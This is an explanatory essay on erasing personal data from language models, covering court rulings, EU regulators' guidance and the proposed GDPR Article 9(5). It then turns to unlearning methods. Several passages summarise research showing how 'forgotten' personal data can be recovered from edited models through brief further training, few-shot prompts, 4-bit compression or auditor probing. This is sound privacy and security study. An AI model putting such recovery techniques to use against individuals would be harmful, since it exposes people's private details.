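In November 2025, two courts ruled within a week of each other, both in copyright cases, on whether a model's weights contain a copy of its training material. In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics, among them "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and got recognisable versions back. They had turned web search off in the custom chatbots they used for these tests.

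LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. It compared the weights with an MP3 file, which discards part of the recording and still counts as a copy, and with a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information across the file. OpenAI had argued that its model only reflects patterns from the entire training set, and that a copy would need an identifiable block of data. The judges thought neither point mattered as long as the lyrics could be reproduced. They also accepted that researchers can detect memorised text from the model's probabilities without seeing the training data, which weakens one of the Hamburg authority's arguments.

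The order has separate parts for the copies in the models and the copies in the chatbot's answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter could at best satisfy the part about answers.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The remaining question was whether the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The court accepted that something intangible can be an "article" for this purpose, so the model could have qualified in principle (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Getty lost on the facts about the model's weights. Justice Joanna Smith ruled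 that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA showed the Munich judges nine texts that the model reproduced on request, while the London judge found that a different kind of model stored no works. Together, the rulings suggest, much as the experiments do, that whether a model contains a work depends on the particular model and work.

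Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025) report in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* that it indicated early on that it would contest whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a further case in the same court against the music generator Suno, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). In London, a judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025). The appeal could therefore succeed without anyone revisiting what the weights contain. The case had come up for hearing in the Court of Appeal by early November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's Court of Justice is also considering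 its first generative AI case, which concerns copyright too. Its Advocate General gave his opinion on 3 November, as McDermott (2026) reports in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*.

Bos could cite the Munich ruling, but only with care, because the lyrics came from hits that many websites had copied, and the judges name repetition as a reason why a model reproduces a text. They also said that a copy exists even if seeing it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. Data protection law would help Bos less here, because its test is what means people are reasonably likely to use. But it would help more in another way, since a diagnosis is personal data in any wording, while copyright protects the wording of a lyric.

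### The European test for an anonymous model

The European Data Protection Board answered the claim about weights in December 2024, five months after the Hamburg paper. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and tells national regulators how to decide in each case. They would proceed roughly as follows:

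1. The regulator asks what the developer built the model to do. If the purpose is to give out personal data from the training set, or to imitate the voice of one person in it, the model is not anonymous and the assessment ends there.
2. For other models, the regulator asks whether anyone could single out a person, link pieces of information about them or infer something new. The EDPB thinks AI models are very likely to need a thorough evaluation at this point.
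3. It works out which means someone would be reasonably likely to use. This depends on the training data, how the company has released the model, what other information is available, the cost and time involved, and the state of technology. The regulator has to consider the company itself as well as outsiders, including those who get hold of the model without permission.
4. It estimates how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model directly, and how likely it is that someone could obtain them through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training.
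5. The company has to supply the evidence, including records of how it designed and tested the model. Passing a test against known attacks proves resistance to those attacks only. If the regulator can't confirm the claim from the documents, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Regulators should take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it doesn't bind a court. It also accepts that some models may pass its test. BVDW relies on the opinion too, arguing that the risk for a well-built model is low enough.

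A filter helps with only half of the fourth step. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may make it less likely that someone obtains data through queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction. If the company guards its weights closely, outsiders can only send queries, and a very good filter might then greatly reduce both risks. But the company's own means of obtaining the data also count, and its engineers can switch the filter off.

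The test is very hard for a general chatbot to pass because the risk must be insignificant for every person. One memorised phone number would be enough to fail it. But a model that fails because it contains a senator's birthday may still contain nothing about Anneke Bos, and she can demand erasure only of data that concern her. The company could therefore stop claiming that its model is anonymous and still answer that nothing suggests *her* data are in it, which may well be right for the address.

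The outcome depends on who has to prove whether the weights contain Bos's data. Under BVDW's procedure, she must first find the chatbot giving out her details. The EDPB places the burden on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. If the company can show that the weights hold neither her address nor her health record, there is nothing in them to erase, and she can only ask it to block what the chatbot might still guess or find on the web. If it can't show that, it can only rely on the search-engine analogy, which helps it very little with her health record.

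## The view that blocking is acceptable until the next retraining

A third group would let the company block Bos's data now, provided that it leaves both items out the next time it trains a model and then retires the old one. This compromise appeals largely because it saves money. If the company waited until 10,000 people had requested deletion, the $78 million estimated for training GPT-4 would come to $7,800 per request. If it planned to train a new model anyway, her request would add only the cost of finding her two items and removing them from the training data. The filter would also need to work only for a limited time.

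The French regulator published the fullest official version of this position in its 5 January 2026 guidance on people's rights over AI training data and models.

### What the French regulator asks for

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective technique because it can erase data "at the heart of the model". It ranks filters second, for cases where retraining is not possible. It describes the practical solutions available so far as either very expensive and delicate or imperfect.

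In Bos's case, the company would first remove the address and the health record from its training data and question the model to see whether it had memorised them. If it had no retraining planned before the deadline for answering her, or could not manage one, it could use a filter until the next training. The CNIL expressly allows a company to retrain periodically, so that one run deals with many requests. Once the new model is ready, the company has to supply it to its users, if necessary under a contract that lets them use only a regularly updated version. The CNIL also wants the company to encourage anyone holding an older version to delete or replace it. A contract can bind business customers, but if the company has released its weights for anyone to download, it can probably only encourage people to delete or replace their copies.

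The regulator also recommends that companies tell people clearly whether they took a request to be about the training data or the model, and what they did in response. It considers this particularly important when a change to the training data has not yet reached the model. If a company could neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, it should admit that. So a letter telling Bos only that "we have deleted your data" would mislead her. A proper letter would explain that the company has erased both files, that a filter now blocks her address and diagnosis, and that the current model may contain them until a new one replaces it.

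The company must also demonstrate that the filter is effective and robust, and the CNIL explains that "robust" means nobody can circumvent it. Taken literally, that standard is very hard to meet, because the filter would have to withstand rephrased questions, other languages and deliberate attacks. The CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to mask personal data in any answer over filters that rely on a list of the people who have objected. A developer must also give the firms that build on its model the means to apply such measures themselves.

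No current technique is satisfactory in every case, so the regulator's first advice to developers is to anonymise their training data or, failing that, to make sure the finished model is anonymous. This is sensible advice for the next model, but it comes too late for the one that already contains Bos's data.

### When a company may decline to retrain

The CNIL accepts that retraining can be disproportionate "temporarily or definitively". This weakens the compromise, because the filter becomes permanent if retraining is definitively disproportionate.

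Whether a response is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data are and what would happen to the person if the model disclosed them. The possible harms include those from false statements, such as chatbot output saying that someone has committed a crime or died. Proportionality also depends on how far the request would interfere with the company's freedom to do business, given the feasibility and cost of complying. For retraining, the CNIL counts computing power, environmental impact, staff and money.

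It gives two examples. In the first, a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure's data from a large language model that correctly informs users about that person's position. In the second, a company has trained a model on real insurance cases to help insurers, without anonymising it, because that would have made it perform worse. A claimant who had never objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions make the model output the financial settlement of their claim. The company must in principle propose a solution.

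The regulator doesn't say the solution has to be retraining, so a good filter might be enough even for the claimant. The examples also differ in several ways at once. The public figure wants to remove accurate information about a public role from a very expensive model, while the claimant wants to remove private financial details from what is probably a smaller and more specialised one. Neither example covers a private person asking about an expensive general model, which is the position of Bos and most people who might write to a chatbot company. Her health record is sensitive enough that the company would at least have to block it, but it is much less clear whether the company would also have to retrain early.

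The legal argument for making Bos wait is also weaker for her health record, which she has more reason to worry about, than for her address. The CNIL justifies the balancing by saying that erasure essentially follows from the right to object, where a company may plead compelling reasons of its own. That reasoning works for the address. But Bos withdrew her consent for the health record, and the GDPR has no step at which a company weighs its interests against a withdrawal. The company could still appeal to proportionality as a general principle of EU law, and a court might be receptive.

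The CNIL warns companies that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today, if methods for unlearning or for identifying people in a model improve. But it sets no date for reviewing a refused request and no limit on how long a person can wait for "the next training".

Not every kind of training ends the wait. Bos gains nothing if the company makes a new version by training the old weights further. The company must start again from random weights or from a copy saved before her data came in, and it needs training data to do so. The CNIL does not require a company that cannot identify people in its training data to keep that data just so that it can retrain later. A company that has deleted its data can still build a new model from new data, but until then it has only the filter.

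### Older rules for data that nobody can delete yet

Organisations had this problem long before language models, with backup tapes and paper archives that they could not edit one entry at a time. Several legal systems already have rules for it.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person demand "restriction", under which the controller may store the data but do little else with them. Section 35 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act replaces erasure with restriction in some cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, accepts in its guidance that an organisation may put data "beyond use" until it can delete them. California's regulations make an allowance for backups. Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law and Article 35 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information make allowances when deletion is difficult.

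| Rule | When it applies | What must stop | Is deletion still due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 18 | The person disputes the data's accuracy, has objected and awaits a decision, prefers restriction to the erasure of unlawfully processed data, or needs the data for a legal claim | Everything except storage, unless the person consents or the use serves legal claims, another person's rights or an important public interest | Depends on the case; after an objection, yes if the person wins |
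| Germany, section 35(1) | Erasing data held in non-automated form is impossible or disproportionately hard, the person has little interest in erasure, and the processing was lawful | The same as under Article 18 | No, restriction takes its place |
| UK, "beyond use" | The organisation cannot yet delete the data for technical reasons | Any use that affects the person, and any access by other organisations | Yes, as soon as it becomes possible |
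| California, backups | The data are on an archived or backup system | Commercial use, sale or disclosure, which ends the delay | Yes, once the business restores the system or uses it in one of those ways |
| China, Article 47 | A legal retention period is still running, or deletion is technically difficult | Everything except storage and necessary security measures | The article sets no later date |
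| Japan, Article 35 | Ceasing use or deleting would be very expensive or otherwise difficult | No fixed list; the business must take alternative measures that protect the person | No, the alternative measures take its place |

Under Article 18, Bos can require the company to restrict its use of her address from the day she objects until it has decided whether its reasons outweigh hers. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, mention making data unavailable to users as one way to do this, which sounds much like a filter. But the restriction covers only the time the company needs to decide. If she wins, the company must erase the address, and Article 18 doesn't give it any extra months to do so.

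Several of these rules fit a chatbot badly because they assume that an organisation can store data without using them, whereas a running model uses its weights for every answer. Read literally, the Chinese rule would require a company to switch the model off if it found deletion too difficult, the same outcome that makes the strict view so hard to accept. To keep it running, the company would have to argue that it stops processing Bos's data once no answer can contain them. That may be right, but the article's wording doesn't settle it.

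The British test is easier to apply to a model, since it depends on whether the organisation uses the data to make decisions about the person or in any other way that affects her. A soup recipe doesn't affect Bos, even if training on her address once adjusted the weights that produced it. The ICO also expects the organisation to deny others access, keep the data secure and commit to deleting them when it can. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers with a good filter could plausibly argue that it meets all four conditions. A company that publishes its weights could not, because anyone can examine them. Even the first company would be stretching the idea, which the ICO developed for data left unused in systems such as backups.

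Developers cannot rely on Germany's rule to argue that a model is too difficult to edit, because the rule applies only to non-automated processing, such as paper files or microfiche. The Japanese rule is the most generous to companies, because high cost alone can excuse them from deleting and nothing in the article later reinstates the duty. Only the British and Californian rules clearly postpone deletion while keeping it due, though the French compromise does the same when the company really intends to retrain.

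### The proposed Article 9(5)

The European Commission has proposed adding a fallback of this kind to the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, to 19 November 2025. One change concerns "special categories" of data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing these unless an exception applies, and a developer that copies billions of web pages inevitably collects some.

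The proposal would add an exception for developing and operating AI in a new Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in a new Article 9(5). The Council of European Dentists' *Digital Omnibus on GDPR*, a critical commentary, reproduces the Commission's wording. The developer would first have to take suitable measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found such data in its training data or model, it would have to remove them. If removal took "disproportionate effort", it would instead have to protect the data, without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. The accompanying recital gives re-engineering a model that has memorised the data as an example of disproportionate effort, so developers of large language models would probably end up protecting the data in most cases instead of removing them.

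Under the Commission's proposal, the developer would have to act as soon as it identified such data, even if nobody had complained. That is an advantage over a system in which people must first discover that a model contains data about them. But a developer that doesn't search thoroughly will identify little of this data.

The new article would cover neither of Bos's items. Her old address isn't legally sensitive data. Her health record is, but the company collected it deliberately and with her consent, and the recital limits the exception to sensitive data that the developer did not need for its purpose. The rule would protect someone whose epilepsy came up in a forum post that the company happened to copy. If it passes, that person will have a written rule about what the company must do when removal is too hard, while Bos will still have to rely on a regulator's reading of the existing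 law.

The member states have since narrowed the exception. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, limits it to "incidental and residual" processing and excludes data that users type into a deployed system. The exception would apply only if removing the data were impossible or took "manifestly" disproportionate effort. Developers would also have to check regularly whether their protective measures work, and document the results throughout the system's life.

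The Council's position, adopted on 21 October, keeps the core of this. According to KIberblick's summary, sensitive data may be present only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. The May draft also exempted companies from deletion when it would take manifestly disproportionate effort, but the summary doesn't include this ground. If the member states dropped it, the article would be far stricter, because retraining a large model is usually possible, though expensive. However, a short news summary could easily have left it out.

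The member states also changed the article that would let developers rely on legitimate interest. In exchange, the Commission had offered people an unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz (2026) observed in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the May draft had removed both provisions from the binding text. The October version restores the provision for developers, as Article 88bis, but refers only to the ordinary right to object in Article 21. Bos could have objected to the use of her address without giving a reason under the Commission's version, whereas under the Council's she would still need one, such as the stalker, and the company could still argue that its own reasons were stronger.

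### Where the negotiations stand

None of this is law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament still has to adopt its own position, and then it and the Council must negotiate a joint text.

Parliament has given the file to two committees. Barczentewicz names the lead negotiators as Aura Salla, a conservative on the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat on the civil liberties committee, who has been openly sceptical. At a hearing in January, Kaljurand objected to a related plan to let AI developers process sensitive data to detect bias, saying it would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The two negotiators' joint draft report, released in late June, largely preserves the safeguards for people's rights from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation,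 Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 13 July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that the two had presented it to their colleagues and that talks on amendments would follow after the summer. By 6 October the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

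In March 2026, EU leaders called for agreement on all the simplification packages by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). This package will miss that deadline because Parliament's position is not due until February 2027.

### The objection that a stopgap becomes permanent

The most important criticism of Article 9(5) is that the Commission's wording sets out what a developer must do when it cannot reasonably remove sensitive data, but not when it must try again. The Council of European Dentists, which makes this point most directly, calls "disproportionate effort" extremely elastic because a company can always describe retraining a model worth millions as an unreasonable burden. It concludes that sensitive data would end up "permanently trapped" in models.

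European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, makes a closely related argument in *Beyond Simplification*. Today the legal question is whether a company should process sensitive data at all. EDRi argues that the new exception would accept that the data are there, leaving only the question of whether removal is feasible. The group expects this to normalise keeping the data, especially alongside the separate plan on detecting bias. A company could claim that it needs sensitive data to test its model for discrimination, and later that removing them would take too much effort. People would still have the legal rights to object and to erasure but would find them extremely difficult to use. EDRi also complains that regulators would have to judge complicated technical claims about effort without a clear benchmark.

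ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* adds that developers have little practical guidance on how they could realistically erase sensitive data from a trained model. It also notes that the exception is not itself a legal basis, so a developer would still need one under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest.

The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, concentrates on the article about legitimate interest. In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that companies could use almost anything they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, and that the article's safeguards only repeat existing duties. It seems right about the safeguards. It probably goes too far in calling the processing automatically lawful, because the article refers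 to the ordinary rule on legitimate interest, which, as KIberblick points out, includes weighing the company's interests against the person's. EDRi claims more cautiously that a special article for AI would encourage regulators and courts to presume that the company's interests prevail. noyb also lists Germany among the plan's supporters, although Germany voted against the package. Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets, so it may well not have objected to the part on AI.

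Officials have mostly answered with assurances. The Commission says it does not intend to weaken protection, and the Irish minister Helen McEntee said the Council's deal would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). These assurances would be more convincing if the Commission had assessed the effects first. According to the Council's note of 1 June, many member states had complained repeatedly that the proposal had no impact assessment, particularly for the changes to the GDPR.

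Barczentewicz of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that supported the exception, gives a more substantial answer. Training on web-scale data makes it practically impossible to avoid collecting some sensitive information, so lawmakers have to decide what should happen to it. Without an exception, a strict reading of Article 9 could make most large language models unlawful, and regulators would probably not enforce it. A binding duty to block the data would protect people whose diagnoses are in those models better than a prohibition that nobody enforces.

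The point about permanence also has a reply. Even if a company cannot edit its current model, it can edit its training collection, and the article covers both. Once the company has found the forum post about someone's epilepsy, it can easily delete the post from the collection, so it would have no excuse for training the next model on it. On this reading, the data would disappear with the old model, which is much the same result as the French compromise.

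The reply depends on companies building their next models from scratch and retiring the old ones. Neither the Commission's text nor the May draft requires them to do so. The regular checks that the member states added are meant to test whether the blocking still works, not whether removal has become feasible. A company could therefore pass every check for ten years while the same data remained in the same weights. To prevent that, Parliament could require developers to reassess whether removal is feasible each time they train a new version, and set a deadline for withdrawing any model that still contains the data.

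## The view that the model should be edited at once

A filter leaves Bos's data in the weights until the next retraining. People who favour approximate unlearning would change the weights now by training the existing model a little further in a way meant to undo what it learned about her.

The main argument for editing at once is speed. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, took about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 processors, which is about five weeks with 2,000 processors running at once. Editing is a much smaller job. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a model of 3 billion weights with 19 different methods, three times each, on four A100s. If an edit takes hours, the company could finish it well before it has to answer Bos on 1 April, and could run another whenever enough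 new requests came in. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) treats speed as especially important for privacy requests, because requests to delete copyrighted text or correct a bias may be less urgent.

An edit, unlike a filter, also stays with the weights, so a firm that later obtains a copy gets the edited version even if it installs nothing else. Nor does the company need to keep a permanent list of addresses to check answers against. Grasshoff and colleagues call unlearning arguably the best feasible way to erase data from a model today, though they identify many problems with it.

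### The formal goal

Training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same text produce two different models. The formal goal therefore compares probabilities over all the models that might result. Let D be the training data, F the items to forget, A the training procedure and U the editing procedure. The edit meets the standard if, for every set S of possible models,

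Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. The left side is the probability that training on everything and then editing gives a model in S. On the right is the probability that training on D \ F, meaning the data without F, gives a model in S. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for rare failures. If both are zero, the edit is as good as exact unlearning.

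Suppose S contains every model that gives Bos's old address when someone asks for it, and that one in 1,000 models trained without her data would do so, by luck or inference. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the probability that the edited model gives the address is at most 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for a retrained model. With ε = 5, the limit rises to about 15%, so a guarantee with a large epsilon protects her very little.

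The standard also rules out suppressing her data too strongly. S could be the set of models that rank her old address as the least likely of all addresses in Utrecht. A model trained without her data would be unlikely to do that, so an edited model must not be much more likely to do it than that model.

Researchers can prove such bounds for some simple models but hardly ever for large language models. The proofs usually assume that training has a single best solution, so that researchers can calculate how far it moves when an item is removed, but language models have no single best solution. The calculation also relies on the Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the table would have 64 billion billion entries. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that need the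 Hessian as impractical for language models. Bogen and colleagues add that researchers developed nearly all the methods with proofs for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "cat" or "dog".

Even a valid proof would cover only the items the company put in F. Xu, Du and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that a model may have learned a fact from records nobody has identified. The proof would not cover a second copy of the rowing club's list, for instance.

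Researchers usually run a small experiment instead of giving a proof. They train a model on some made-up or old personal data, edit the model, and compare it with a control model that was never trained on the data.

### How the edits work

Most methods adjust the weights, written θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

L_forget is small when the model does badly on the data to forget. L_retain is small when the model still does well on a sample of other text, and α sets how much L_retain counts.

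The oldest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that makes Bos's street more likely after the words "Anneke Bos lives at", and gradient ascent moves it the other way. It is hard to know when to stop, because gradient ascent increases the model's error on the street, which has no upper limit. This error is the negative logarithm of the street's probability, so it is 0.1 when the probability is 90%, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. The procedure can keep lowering the probability long after the address is too unlikely for anyone to see, and this can damage the model's other abilities.

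To preserve the model's other abilities, developers add a term, L_retain, that either continues ordinary training on other text or penalises changes in the model's predictions for that text. Zhang and colleagues report that, in one set of tests, gradient ascent reduced a model's performance by 18% with such a term and by nearly 100% without it.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) builds in a brake. It comes from a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse one, in this case the old address. Let r be the probability that the edited model gives the old answer, divided by the probability that the original gave it. NPO minimises

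(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how soon the brake takes hold. The strength of the push is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1 it starts at 1, drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. A related approach trains the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know".

Other methods change the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles these numbers for text the model should forget and keeps them stable for other text.

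These methods don't require knowing which weights store an address, and they may fail to change those weights. *LACUNA* (2026) provides models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights with planted personal data, so researchers can measure how precisely an edit targets the weights that store the data.

### Tests on personal data

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped the field. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, has 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels to check whether an edited model continues a passage word for word, answers questions about it, shows signs of having trained on it, and is still useful for other things. Chen and colleagues object that both benchmarks test only how a model responds when asked, not what happens when someone tries to recover the data.

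Their own study used real emails that a regulator had made public from Enron, the American energy company. They trained a model on personal details of the people in the emails, such as email addresses, then edited it using a fifth of the details meant to be removed. They then asked the model for the details directly, and asked again after briefly training it on 50 examples.

| Model | Details recovered by asking | After brief further training | Score on other questions |
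|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Edited with gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| Edited with NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Edited with RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Control, never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look excellent when tested only with direct questions. A little further training recovered almost as much personal data as it did from the original model, although gradient ascent and RMU required ten passes through the examples instead of three. RMU came close to the control, but the model lost most of its ability to answer other questions. The control's 13% is probably due to guessing, since many work email addresses follow from a person's name and employer.

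Some edits made the data easier to recover. One method that retrains the model on mismatched answers raised direct recovery to 41%. Another, which trains the model to give a substitute answer, reduced direct recovery to zero, but the details returned in 31% of cases when the question included a few examples, which any chatbot user can add.

The details that Chen and colleagues left out of the edit became about as hard to recover as those they included. They call this a ripple effect and find that it follows similarities in how items affect the weights during training, and is unrelated to who had emailed whom. The edit may mostly have taught the model to stop giving out email addresses, which protects people who never asked but falls well short of deleting one person's data. An analysis of the layers supports this reading, because most methods mainly changed the last layers and left the middle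 ones largely unchanged.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion weights until both could recall every detail. They then edited the models to remove the data and gave auditors full access to them. After a form of gradient ascent, one model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet the auditors recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by checking which answers the edit had made suspiciously unlikely. Training models to say "I don't know" protected years of birth no better. NPO protected the data better, though a wider search still recovered more than guessing would. The same procedure recovered nothing useful from a control model that had not been trained on the data.

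The 97% figure measures matching characters, and the postcode test covered only five people. Still, the test shows how gradient ascent can fail the formal standard by overshooting. The edit pushed the correct postcode to the bottom of the list, and a model that had never seen that postcode would not have ranked it last.

### Compression and further training

Operators often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, storing each weight in fewer bits. One simple method divides the largest weight in a block by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits, and rounds every weight in the block to the nearest multiple of the result. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and an edit has changed another weight from 0.312 to 0.308. With 8 bits, the multiples are 0.00625 apart, and the two values round to different ones. With 4 bits, the multiples are 0.1 apart and both values round to 0.3, which erases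 the edit.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that compressing an edited model can restore much of the knowledge the editing removed. They tested six unlearning methods on the news and novels in the MUSE benchmark. Models edited with a constraint to protect other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to 4 bits. The researchers attributed this to the small training steps developers use when editing to avoid damaging the model. For one comparable model, these steps were about a thirtieth of the size used in ordinary training.

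Most of this now looks like a software fault. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, examined seven public collections of unlearning code, including the one Zhang and colleagues used. Five of them, when run on a single processor, stored the weights in a 16-bit format and rounded them to the nearest value after every step, so small updates were lost each time and never added up. In the two most widely used collections, between 83% and 95% of the weights never changed. Those that did were close to zero, where 4-bit compression is most likely to erase the change.

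Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding, making it go up or down at random so that small steps add up on average. This cut the compressed model's score for reproducing forgotten news articles word for word from 30.2 to 0.09. The repaired models had forgotten too much by then, so an earlier stopping point gives a fairer comparison. At that point, compression raised the score by 24.9 points with the faulty rounding and by 2.1 with the random rounding. Some coarser kinds of compression still restored forgotten text.

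Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of their made-up personal data, and *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits with a method that alters the model's internal representations. A company can also test the compressed version before releasing it.

Further training is a harder problem. If the company publishes its weights, anyone can train them. Even if it doesn't, it may sell a service that lets customers train the model on their own examples, and Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a service too. A stranger who can only question the chatbot can't train the model, so an edit protects Bos better in a closed product than in a published model.

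One promising remedy is distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this by training a new model, with the same design but random starting weights, to copy an edited model's predictions. The copy was much slower than the edited model to relearn what the edit had hidden, though the gain was smaller when the edit used RMU to remove arithmetic ability. The copy never trains directly on Bos's data, and it can pick up what the edit left in the old weights only through the predictions. But the company has to train a whole new model, so it loses much of the speed that made editing attractive.

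### Many requests in a row

Editing a model once is easier than editing it repeatedly. A chatbot with millions of users will receive deletion requests continually, and each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have already changed. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that edits made one after another do more damage than the same edits made independently, and that the damage worsens as the sequence continues.

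The longest such test is probably in *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 300 requests in sequence on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful text. These are its results for Llama 3 8B after the last request. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Closeness to the control on the deleted data (1 = the same) | MMLU | GSM8K |
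|---|---|---|---|
| Control, never trained on the deleted data | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on other text | 0.55 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0.59 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Plain gradient ascent destroyed the model. FIT, the group's own system, did far better by skipping repetitive text, choosing a gentler or harsher method for each request, and editing only the quarter of the layers that mattered most for that request. It also held up best after compression to 4 bits. On the larger Qwen3-14B, FIT came closer to the control on the deleted data, at 0.89, but the model lost about ten points on the mathematics problems.

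Three hundred requests is still a small number for a popular chatbot. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) proposes a different way to stop edits from interfering with one another, but also notes that each new edit must preserve the effect of the earlier ones without access to the data they targeted. If the company erases Bos's files in March, it can't use them in June to check whether her edit has survived the edits made since.

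In practice, "at once" may also mean with the next batch of requests. *ICCU* (2026) calls it impractical to update a model for every request and assumes that operators collect requests and process them periodically. That is still likely to be much faster than waiting for a new model. But a company has little reason to keep editing if the chatbot gets noticeably worse, and Grasshoff and colleagues say it is unclear how far such damage would excuse the company from acting on a deletion request. They add that systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy.

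### A fast edit with exact deletion behind it

The best version of this view may rely on the edit only briefly. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes that developers log the order of the training data, the random numbers and the size of each step. To delete an item, they could then go back to a copy of the model saved before the item first appeared and replay the rest of the training without it. For urgent requests, the system would first make an approximate edit, briefly retrain on other data, and test the result for leaks and lost ability. If the edited model failed any test, the system would run the exact replay.

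The first version of the paper tested replay only on a toy model. A later version shows that replay can work exactly for models of up to 2.8 billion weights, with every weight matching a separate run in which the deleted items had no effect. But replaying the largest model's training took 3,136 seconds, nearly as long as the original run's 3,183, because the deleted items were scattered and the replay had to start at the beginning. On average, deleting one randomly placed item means repeating about half the training, and deleting 20 means repeating 95%.

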